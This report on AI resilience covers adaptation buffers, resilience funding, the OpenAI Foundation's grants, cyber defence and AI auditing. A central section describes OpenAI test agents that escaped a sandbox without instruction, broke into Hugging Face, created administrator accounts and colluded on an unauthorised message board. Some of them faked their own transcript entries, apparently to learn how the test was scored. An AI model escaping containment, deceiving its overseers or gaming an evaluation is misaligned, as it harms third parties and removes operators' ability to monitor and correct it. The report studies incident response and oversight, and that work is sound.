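The lag of open-weight models can differ by capability, so a single figure for it would not measure how long each buffer lasts. An open-weight model might match the leading models at writing software within months but take much longer in virology, particularly if its developer removed dangerous material from the training data. The lag also depends on whether "available" means that anyone can download a model or that someone can run it on an ordinary computer, since the second may take longer.

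The buffer can also end without a new open-weight release. Toner warns that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Someone may steal a model, or a person with legitimate access may leak it. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama appeared online a week after Meta began giving researchers access to it. An attacker might get around the safeguards on a leading model and use it directly. The buffer lasts only until the first of these happens, so the typical release lag is closer to an upper limit on the buffer than to a safe planning assumption.

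On the other hand, the physical obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor point to can give defenders more time than the model lag suggests.

Toner accepts that the strategy could fail. If several dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and conflict between countries, she would not "particularly like our chances". She also limits the argument to misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to new weapons in human hands but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

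### What societies have done so far

Bengio and colleagues call current efforts to build resilience against AI risks "uneven and largely untested". Some measures, such as plans for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature, while others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage. There is little evidence of how well most of them work against harms involving AI.

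The report groups measures by whether they help society resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to a shock. For a biological attack, its examples are DNA screening, outbreak detection and quarantine, medical stockpiles, and stronger international rules. These measures come from experience with threats that did not involve AI. That experience is relevant because a hospital treats an infection the same way regardless of who designed the pathogen, but it is less useful for predicting how often attacks would occur or whether several might happen at once.

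A natural outbreak can test detection, hospitals and the supply of vaccines, but not whether screening would stop someone trying to avoid it. So remedies may get more testing than preventive measures, even though prevention matters more when the harm is irreversible.

Bengio and colleagues attribute the lack of investment partly to how widely the benefits are spread. A railway station owner who pays for air filters protects passengers, their families and their colleagues, but can't charge most of them for it. Governments could share the cost through tax credits, or promise to buy a vaccine before anyone has developed it. Liability rules and insurance are further options.

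Funding for resilience was small compared with investment in AI when the report came out in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute had awarded grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in total, for work on protecting societal systems. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint fund of $2 million. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

That comparison somewhat exaggerates the neglect, because most of the $33.9 billion pays for products, and hospitals and public health agencies already spend money on defences that would help. Comparing spending on adaptation with spending on safeguards inside AI models would be more informative. Climate policy has a figure of this kind. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation.

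Researchers have since urged preparation more strongly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists preparing for biological and chemical threats and helping institutions recover from disruption among its goals. It says that government preparation for AI-enabled terrorism may be "particularly crucial in the coming months".

### Measuring how ready a society is

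To decide where to spend money, a government needs to know where it is weak. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon et al., 2025) proposes assessing this before a shock by measuring three things. Vulnerability is the set of background conditions that make a society more likely to suffer harm. Coping capacity is what the society can use to respond and recover immediately after a shock. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm.

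For biological and chemical attacks, indicators of vulnerability could include the population's health and density, and whether extremist groups are active. Coping capacity could include trained emergency workers and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity could include long-term health planning and the screening of DNA orders. Screening is prevention, so a country could improve its result on these indicators without becoming better at recovery.

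Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public data. They found room for improvement in medical stockpiles, supply chains, the screening of purchases and preparedness training. But they did not calculate an overall score. They had no defined standard of adequate resilience, and many of their sources were international rankings. A country can rank highly and still be badly prepared if the others are worse.

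Nobody has yet validated the framework. Gandhi and colleagues call their choice of indicators "indicative only" and leave its justification to future work. Validation would require evidence that countries that do better on the indicators suffer less harm or recover faster, which is hard to get because few relevant shocks have occurred. An untested indicator can mislead. For example, two countries might hold the same number of masks, but one might need two days to distribute them and the other two months.

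One proposal is for AI developers to consider a country's resilience when deciding how strict their safeguards should be there. This may make sense for harms that stay local, but it makes much less sense for contagious disease, because an outbreak can spread from a well-prepared country to a badly prepared one, and a user can ask an AI for help in one country and act in another.

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to companies that deploy AI agents. A company can increase society's vulnerability by spreading agents through important services, and can also increase society's coping capacity by giving customers ways to stop an agent or undo its mistakes. The researchers defined 16 indicators and looked for evidence of them in 21 public documents from Microsoft.

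Microsoft's published documents covered indicators best where resilience fitted the company's product strategy, such as security products and tests of what agents can do. Coverage was weaker where a commitment might conflict with commercial interests, such as on emergency shutdown, help for people harmed by an agent, and public disclosure of incidents. Microsoft's practices may differ from what it had published. Simons and colleagues have not tested whether other researchers would classify the documents the same way, or whether companies that cover more indicators have fewer or less severe incidents.

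### The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme

The largest funding pledge comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that began as OpenAI. In October 2025 it promised a combined $25 billion for health and "AI resilience". Newsday later reported that the foundation had not said how quickly it would distribute the money.

Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who leads the programme, makes the case for it in his June 2026 essay *Resilience in the age of AI*. He compares AI to fire and electricity. Fire kept people warm but burned down cities until societies developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire brigades and building codes. Electricity caused fires and electrocutions after it reached Manhattan in 1882, and became much safer through insulated wires, circuit breakers, testing laboratories and a national code. He argues that AI needs similar institutions within years, though by his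 account they took millennia to develop for fire and decades for electricity.

The history supports his claim that technical fixes to the product are not enough. It is less reassuring about timing, since many people died while societies worked out what to do. The analogy also fits accidents better than misuse, because attackers look for ways round new defences, while accidental fires don't adapt to building codes. And building codes are usually compulsory. A foundation can pay for work on standards, but it can't oblige AI developers in general to follow them.

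Zaremba names four initial areas:

- Biological resilience covers keeping dangerous materials and expertise from attackers, spotting outbreaks early, and improving protective equipment, air cleaning and medical countermeasures.
- Cyber resilience concentrates on organisations that cannot afford the defences they need.
- AI model safety covers independent evaluation and research on keeping models under human control.
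- Work on young people begins with independent research into how AI affects them.

Much of this is prevention. Safer models and stricter control of dangerous materials are meant to stop harm, while outbreak detection and medical countermeasures limit harm that has begun. Zaremba uses "resilience" to cover both, and the essay does not divide the $25 billion pledge between them, so readers cannot tell how much will go to recovery.

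According to the essay, the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and would soon publish them. The essay names no recipients, and on 1 October 2026 the foundation's home page still linked to it as the latest news on the programme. The foundation has been more open about its health programme. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million in grants that September and named some of the projects receiving them.

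The company OpenAI has separate projects under the same label. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 projects on economic opportunity and societal resilience. One grant goes to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative for an international system to share warnings about biological threats from AI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*. The company also gives selected biodefence teams access to its life sciences model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments* reports that two of them, Fourth Eon and SecureDNA, use it for DNA screening. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyber defence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

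The foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI's success because it owns 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The $130 million in resilience grants is a thousandth of that, but far more than the roughly $7.6 million the foundation gave away for all purposes in 2024. The foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion across its programmes in 2026.

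The foundation's stake in OpenAI funds its work but also creates a conflict of interest. Faster AI sales can make the foundation richer while increasing the risks it pays others to manage. The conflict is sharpest in model safety, where the foundation wants to support independent evaluators. An evaluator that got most of its income from the foundation might hesitate to publish a result that hurt OpenAI.

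Observer reports that critics worry about AI's energy use and its effects on jobs and mental health as OpenAI's commercial arm races to dominate the industry. Those complaints concern the company more than the foundation's grants. Simons and colleagues raise an objection that applies to the programme's language. They note that technology companies, including OpenAI, have used "resilience" when promoting their philanthropy or opposing regulation. Talk of resilience can make the spread of AI sound inevitable and leave everyone else responsible for adjusting to it.

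The grants could still be useful despite this objection, since a good outbreak monitoring system would help people regardless of who paid for it. But the objection does apply if the grants replace restraint by the company. Outsiders could better judge whether that is happening if the foundation published the recipients, the amounts and the conditions attached, including whether evaluators may publish findings about OpenAI without its approval.

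## Security that limits a breach and speeds recovery

Cyber resilience, one of the four areas in the OpenAI Foundation's programme, starts from the assumption that some intruders will get in. Security teams used to put most of their effort into an outer barrier, such as a firewall between a company's network and the internet, and trusted nearly everything inside it. An intruder who got past the barrier could then go almost anywhere. Most teams now keep the barrier but also try to limit how far an intruder can go, notice the intrusion sooner and repair the damage faster.

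### The four NIST goals

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out this approach in Special Publication 800-160, Volume 2, a guide for engineers. It gives a system four goals:

- Anticipate: stay informed about possible attacks and prepared for them.
- Withstand: keep essential functions going during an attack.
- Recover: restore functions during and after an attack.
- Adapt: change the system, or what it is used for, as threats and technology change.

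NIST's goals are close to the four verbs in the definition of resilience, except that NIST puts preparation first. The guide focuses mainly on skilled attackers who may stay hidden inside a system for months. Recovering from such an attack is harder than recovering from an accident, such as a faulty update, because the attackers may try to return after engineers remove them. If a company restores its servers but leaves the intruder a way back in, it has met the third goal, recovery, only briefly.

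### How each measure changes the loss

Suppose an intruder takes over one of a company's 100 computers and then one more every hour. After 48 hours, staff notice, disconnect the 49 affected computers and rebuild them one at a time, at two hours each. The last one returns 98 hours later, by which time the company has lost 2,450 computer-hours. The table shows how each of three measures, used alone, would change this.

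| Measure | Computers affected | Hours until the last returns | Computer-hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 98 | 2,450 |
| Network separated into groups of ten | 10 | 20 | 110 |
| Detection after 2 hours instead of 48 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Rehearsed restoration, at one hour each | 49 | 49 | 1,225 |

Separating the network cuts the number of affected computers by a factor of five. It cuts the loss by a factor of 22 because each affected computer also waits less time for repair. Early detection gives the best result here, but only because staff disconnect the computers as soon as they notice the breach. These figures exclude stolen data. An intruder may copy data within minutes, and restoring the computers does not undo the theft.

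Credentials, the passwords or digital keys that give access to a system, are less useful to a thief if they expire quickly. A stolen credential that expires after an hour soon stops working, while a permanent one works until somebody cancels it. But an intruder who is still inside the system can steal the next one.

Backups help only if they date from before the intrusion. A company that keeps daily copies for a week and discovers an intruder after ten days has no copy it can trust. Late detection can therefore slow recovery as well as increase the damage.

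A company also needs to know that these measures work under pressure. Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners* quotes a statement by the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. It told business leaders that they had to not only have controls but also be confident that the controls would perform in a real incident.

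### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The models ran as agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The agents escaped the sandbox and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that other people publish. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the internal model carried out most of the attack.

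The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to unusual activity by agents in a test, but they advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents overload a shared software service; OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it, and rebuilds it |
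| 7–8 July | Security tests resume, and agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert warns OpenAI of suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role publicly |
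| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, after a language model sorted its security alerts and several of them together pointed to a break-in. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes, any day of the week. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public account that Hugging Face had stopped the activity and begun containment before the two companies' teams made contact.

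Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until a week after the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI, and at first nothing linked it to Hugging Face. Staff made the connection when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

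Monitoring shortens an incident only if the warning reaches someone who understands it and can stop the system. More alerts might not have helped OpenAI, which had already received some. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. One team had seen the agents' unauthorised messages and internet access in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand how important the messages were.

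#### Containment and repair

Hugging Face closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and cut off most of the research environment's internet access. It also began rebuilding the compromised systems.

Stopping the research model took longer. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work using that family of models, but another copy turned up on 29 July. Even a developer that controls a model can switch it off only where it knows the model is running. OpenAI is now building tools to let staff halt all tests of a given type at once.

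The first rebuild, in early July, shows that rebuilding quickly is not enough. OpenAI had a new version of the shared service running less than six hours after it opened the incident. OpenAI had blocked the known weakness, but the agents found another and were back on the internet by 8 July. After the second incident, OpenAI removed the service from that environment.

The agents also stole a key that they could use to create new administrator credentials. They took it on 13 July and it still worked on 19 July, so replacing the individual credentials would not have kept them out.

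#### What Hugging Face lost

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the machines that serve Hugging Face's datasets and gained administrator control of part of its systems. They downloaded four private collections of the company's code and copied some private test data into a public dataset. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to be related to security tests. They also read search records. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or the software it distributes.

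For an intruder with that much access, this is a small loss. Some internal barriers held, and the systems refused several of the agents' requests for further secrets. But the agents were looking for something narrow. Hugging Face believed they wanted the answers to the test, while Forlini reports that outside investigators concluded they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. An attacker who wanted customers' private data might have taken far more with the same access, so the small loss is only weak evidence that Hugging Face contained the breach well.

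Open-weight models can help defenders investigate a breach when commercial models block their requests. Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions from its breach with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It used an open-weight model on its own computers instead, and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need it.

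#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has made its sandboxes more isolated and now monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models during tests and training. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting dangerous behaviour. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that a most-severe alert is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. If both limits held, the worst behaviour would continue for about an hour after the monitor flagged it. In July, nine days passed between the start of the break-in and OpenAI's discovery that it was responsible.

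OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI tested this by replaying old records, but it had already used this incident to improve the monitor's ability to recognise such behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle a different kind of attack. The replay also doesn't show how staff would have responded to the alert, and in June they had let the test continue.

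OpenAI also found that restoring the safeguards it had left out of the test, which are the standing instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, could reduce the models' tendency to attack other systems more than 100-fold. But it can't keep those safeguards on in every test, because it needs to know what the models could do without them.

The response also slowed OpenAI's research. OpenAI paused one kind of training for the latest models it planned to release, and on 26 August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart to 28 August. On 20 September another agent bypassed limits on internet access during training and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and, by 25 September, had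 announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. The repairs did not contain every agent, which is a reason to judge them also by how quickly staff notice and stop an escape.

### Finding flaws, fixing them and installing the fix

The agents got as far as they did partly by finding previously unknown software flaws. AI can find such flaws for defenders too, but, as OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* puts it, a vulnerability report "does not protect an organization". A flaw stays dangerous until the software's developer writes a patch (a correction to the software) and everyone who uses the software installs it.

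In the July incident, agents exploited one flaw in the shared software service for about nine days before staff opened an incident, and staff then blocked it in less than six hours. Most of the exposure came before discovery, so finding the flaw sooner would have helped a great deal. OpenAI ran its own copy of the service, so it could change the software at once. It told the software's developer about the flaw on 6 July, but other companies using the same software had to wait for a patch or find their own way to block the flaw.

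On 19 July, the agents used another flaw, which was in the Linux operating system and already public. OpenAI's machine was still running a vulnerable version, so discovering the flaw sooner would not have protected the company.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports OpenAI president Greg Brockman's statement that an AI tool found 13 security problems on his personal website in about 15 minutes, and that dealing with them took another hour. Repair took about four times as long as discovery even in this much simpler case, where Brockman did not have to persuade anyone else to install anything. A hospital might have to test a patch on its medical equipment and then find a time when it can switch the equipment off.

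The time organisations take to install patches limits the value of finding flaws faster. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a program with a serious flaw, and attackers will be able to find and exploit it in 90 days. Without AI, defenders need 60 days to find the flaw and write a patch. With AI, they have the patch almost immediately. The table shows how many organisations are still exposed on day 90, depending on how long it takes half of those without the patch to install it.

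| | Half install every 10 days | Half install every 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Patch ready on day 60 | 125 | about 707 |
| Patch ready on day 0 | about 2 | about 354 |

Faster discovery removes 98 per cent of the exposure when organisations install quickly, but only half of it when they install slowly. With a patch that is ready only on day 60, cutting the installation time from 60 days to 10 would protect more organisations than having the patch two months earlier. (Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to work out what was wrong.)

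AI can also find flaws faster than people can fix them. If a company fixes 20 flaws a week and AI raises the number it finds each week from 20 to 100, it will have a backlog of 800 known flaws after ten weeks. Knowing about them still helps, because the company can fix the worst first, but the number of flaws found would be a poor measure of how much safer it had become.

It is risky for everyone to install a patch at the same time, as the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 showed. But releasing a patch in stages leaves the last group exposed for longer. A company might accept a delay of hours for a flaw that attackers are already using, and a delay of a week for one that is hard to reach.

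Limiting how far an intruder can go is the main protection while a patch is missing. Doug Merritt, who runs the cloud security company Aviatrix, told CyberScoop that a breach's impact depends on how far a compromised account can get before anyone notices, and that no patching tool solves this. His company sells containment products, but the example of the 100 computers supports the same conclusion.

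### The defender's window

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes a "defender's window", a narrowing opportunity for defenders to close security gaps with AI before attackers exploit them. The company had joined more than 150 organisations in a call to use this window. The idea applies the adaptation buffer to cyberattacks and adds the claim that the new capability itself helps defenders prepare.

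The window exists only if defenders get the best models before attackers get anything comparable. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI began restricting some of its cyber capabilities to trusted defenders. Within months, other companies had released open-weight models that OpenAI described as only a few months behind the leading ones. This supports the claim that the window is short. In the calculation above, 90 days was enough only for organisations that install patches quickly.

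The claim also has weaknesses. An OpenAI official, Sasha Baker, said in April that attackers "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm", according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). Defenders have no window left to prepare for attacks that an ordinary model can already support. In July, the attacker was a leading developer's own model, which attacked before any outside defender could use it. OpenAI also sells the tools it urges defenders to adopt, which is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't profit from the warning, though it doesn't make the warning wrong.

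#### Promises and results

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given selected defenders early access to AI models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses Claude Mythos Preview, which the company does not plan to make generally available. OpenAI's programme is more widely open, and its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI argues that broad access favours defenders because it makes flaws quicker and easier to find, prioritise and fix. A wider programme reaches more of the organisations that have to install patches, but is more likely to let an attacker in by mistake.

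In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyber defence. According to The Straits Times, this consists of subsidised access to OpenAI's own security tools, training and technical support, so the cost to OpenAI may be well below $1 billion. The support is meant first for American water utilities, electricity grids, local governments, community banks and non-profits, with partner countries to follow. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants recipients to use the support within six months.

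Those figures measure what OpenAI is offering, not how many flaws the users fixed, how long patches took to reach working systems, or whether breaches became less damaging. A useful test would record these outcomes before and after a group of utilities received the tools, and compare them with outcomes at similar utilities still waiting for the tools. Since the support is supposed to reach many organisations within six months, OpenAI could introduce it in stages and let outside researchers make the comparison.

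#### Who can use early access

Early access may favour large organisations, which already employ people who can run the tools and act on the results. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* notes that hospitals, school districts and water utilities often lack the capacity to operate such models themselves. A subsidy for the model does not pay for night staff to read its alerts or a spare pump to run while engineers update the first.

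The best reply is that small organisations use software made by large ones. If a cloud company finds and fixes a flaw in its service, every customer benefits without doing anything. This helps much less with software that customers install themselves, and least with old equipment whose manufacturer no longer writes patches.

OpenAI also plans to reach small organisations through security companies that manage their defences. These companies supply staff that small organisations lack, but each has access to many clients' systems, so an intruder who breaks into one company may be able to reach all its clients. TechInformed cites a 2026 report by the security firm Guardz in which the largest campaign against computers and other devices abused the kind of remote-management tools that such companies use. Clients can limit the danger by giving a security company only the permissions it needs and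 keeping backups that it cannot delete.

Defenders of any size can also lose a hosted model when they need it. Hugging Face could not use the commercial models it first tried during its investigation. Constellation Research reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was unavailable along with Fable 5 during the suspension of June 2026. A hospital that gives its security work to an AI service needs a fallback for that service too, such as a second model or staff who can disconnect an infected machine by hand.

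## Auditing the capacity to recover

A hospital's security plan may say that staff will disconnect infected machines by hand, but patients and regulators can't tell from the plan whether staff could do this on a Saturday night. An independent auditor can find out by examining more than the paperwork.

An audit of AI can examine how a model behaved in tests, what safety rules an organisation has and how closely staff follow them, or the organisation's capacity to recover. Recovery means detecting a failure, containing it and restoring service, and an organisation can demonstrate that capacity only in a real incident or a drill. A company with a well-tested model and sensible rules may still recover badly if its staff do not act on alerts, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026.

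### Evidence that recovery works

To judge how fast an organisation recovers, an auditor needs complete, timestamped logs that the AI system cannot alter. The logs should begin before staff noticed the fault, because operators often measure recovery time only from when they begin to investigate. If there has been no recent incident, the auditor can use timed drills instead.

A message that a backup has finished shows that a copy exists, but not that staff can restore it. The auditor can pick a saved copy at random, ask staff to restore it on a spare machine, and check that it includes the model's standing instructions and filters. The auditor should also check who can delete the copies, since the agent that wiped PocketOS's database also deleted the backups.

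Rotas and training records are some evidence that people could take over from an AI system, but watching those people do the work for an hour is better evidence. A list of findings alone is no protection, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank showed. For weaknesses found in earlier audits, the auditor can recreate the original failure and see whether it still happens.

### A plan that passes on paper

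The bank in the earlier example, whose customers report stolen cards through an AI assistant, has an impact tolerance of four hours and a written plan for switching to telephone staff if the assistant goes wrong. Auditors read the plan and find named people, target times, nightly backups and the board's approval. According to the plan, customers could report cards by telephone within 75 minutes, so the bank passes.

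The auditors then run a drill at 7 pm on a Friday without telling the staff. They use a copy of the assistant that gives wrong answers to invented customers. One executive knows about the drill and can stop it.

| Step | Plan | Drill | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff notice the wrong answers | 10 minutes | 95 minutes | The alert went to an inbox that nobody reads after six |
| Staff switch the assistant off | 5 minutes | 40 minutes | The manager named in the plan had left, and her deputy lacked permission |
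| Telephone staff take over | 60 minutes | 150 minutes | Half the numbers on the call-out list were out of date |
| Total | 75 minutes | 285 minutes | The bank missed its tolerance by 45 minutes |

A careful reader could have caught the manager's departure by comparing the plan with a staff list, but it would have been much harder to predict from documents that 95 minutes would pass before anyone noticed.

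Testing each step separately can also make a plan look more reliable than it is. If a plan has four steps that each work nine times in ten and fail independently, all four will work only about 66 per cent of the time.

If the bank fixes these faults and passes a second drill, that will still be weak evidence that the plan works. After a single success, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the plan's failure rate is 95 per cent. Easier, partial drills, such as restoring one backup a week, can add evidence between full ones.

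Audit criteria can also become targets. If auditors score only how quickly the bank switches the assistant off, the bank can install an automatic cut-off so sensitive that harmless surges in traffic trip it every week. Auditors can make this harder by varying the fault and the time of day, and by measuring the service customers receive, such as the share of stolen cards customers can report within four hours.

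### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Auditors would use confidential information to check the companies' claims about safety and security. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

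The proposal treats the whole company as the main object of an audit, because an accurate finding about one product may not hold for the company as a whole. A public chatbot may have strong safeguards while an internal model has weaker ones and wider permissions. An audit of OpenAI's public products alone could have missed the danger from the internal model behind most of the July attack.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

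| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, with a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Key systems, samples of logs, past incidents, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 |
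| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

The levels describe how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could reach a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

Auditors would examine a company's incident response procedures when reviewing its governance, and a serious incident would trigger a new review. But the methods listed for the four levels do not include a timed recovery drill. Regular unannounced inspections appear only at AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues considered infeasible when they wrote.

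Auditors could run a recovery drill at AAL-2 instead of waiting until AAL-4. They already repeat a sample of the company's own model tests at AAL-2, and they could also ask staff to find and stop every running copy of one model. OpenAI's staff would probably have failed that drill in July 2026, when they overlooked a running copy for six days.

The proposal covers developers, not the organisations that depend on them. Brundage and colleagues left out wider social effects, including the loss of human skills and greater vulnerability to power cuts, though they don't oppose auditing for them. A developer could therefore do well in an audit while the banks that use its model have nobody to take over if the model fails. A financial regulator or the banks' own auditors would have to check whether they do.

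Another objection is that an audit describes a system at one point in time, but the system keeps changing. If changes that invalidate a finding occur at random, on average once every 30 days, the chance that the finding still holds after 90 days is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. They would monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically and periodically review slower ones, such as management. By the same logic, a finding that a bank's telephone fallback works should expire when the bank cuts its telephone staff, even if the AI model stays the same.

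### The outside investigation of the July breach

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let in investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work. Redwood Research's 2026 report of the same title is a copy, so the two do not independently confirm each other.

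Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They had planned to stay for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to see more data. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

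Investigators established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts were also found to contain faked entries, where an agent had run a different command from the one on record. The known fakes were small, obvious tests, but there may have been others that were better hidden. An auditor who relied on such transcripts to judge detection or containment would need a second record that the agents could not reach.

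To check how complete their data were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Auditors could test recovery records the same way, for example by picking customer complaints at random and checking whether each fault appears in the operator's log. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

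The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes, and one missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in the analysis but were not confident that they would have detected it.

The investigation provides little evidence about recovery. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the breach, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned repairs. The investigation also covered events only through 13 July, a week before OpenAI began containment.

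METR had recently called for broader investigations in which outsiders would check whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the causes of an incident, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

OpenAI did seek outside advice on its repairs. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, CrowdStrike helped validate key findings and identify changes to technology and procedures. But OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as an adviser, a different role from that of an auditor who reports to the public.

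Secrecy also limited the published report. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. This statement helps readers judge the report, but they cannot check whether it is true.

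METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigators also wrote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of the wording and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. Refusing a fee therefore removes only one source of pressure, because an investigator who needs a company's permission still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

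A commenter on LessWrong's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called the terms of access extremely restrictive. They wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, with laws to compel companies if necessary. Stronger access would help most with the questions that OpenAI excluded, because those concern OpenAI's own performance.

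### Audit rules in Illinois, California and the White House accord

From 2028, Illinois will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with very large amounts of computing to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) described the act that month as the only AI law in the United States that required outside audits.

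The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act's requirements, including the duty to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so the audit covers part of recovery. But the Act sets no recovery time and requires no drill. If a developer promises in its framework only that managers will meet within two days of an incident, it can comply by holding the meeting. A promise to stop every copy of a model within an hour would give the auditor a capability to test.

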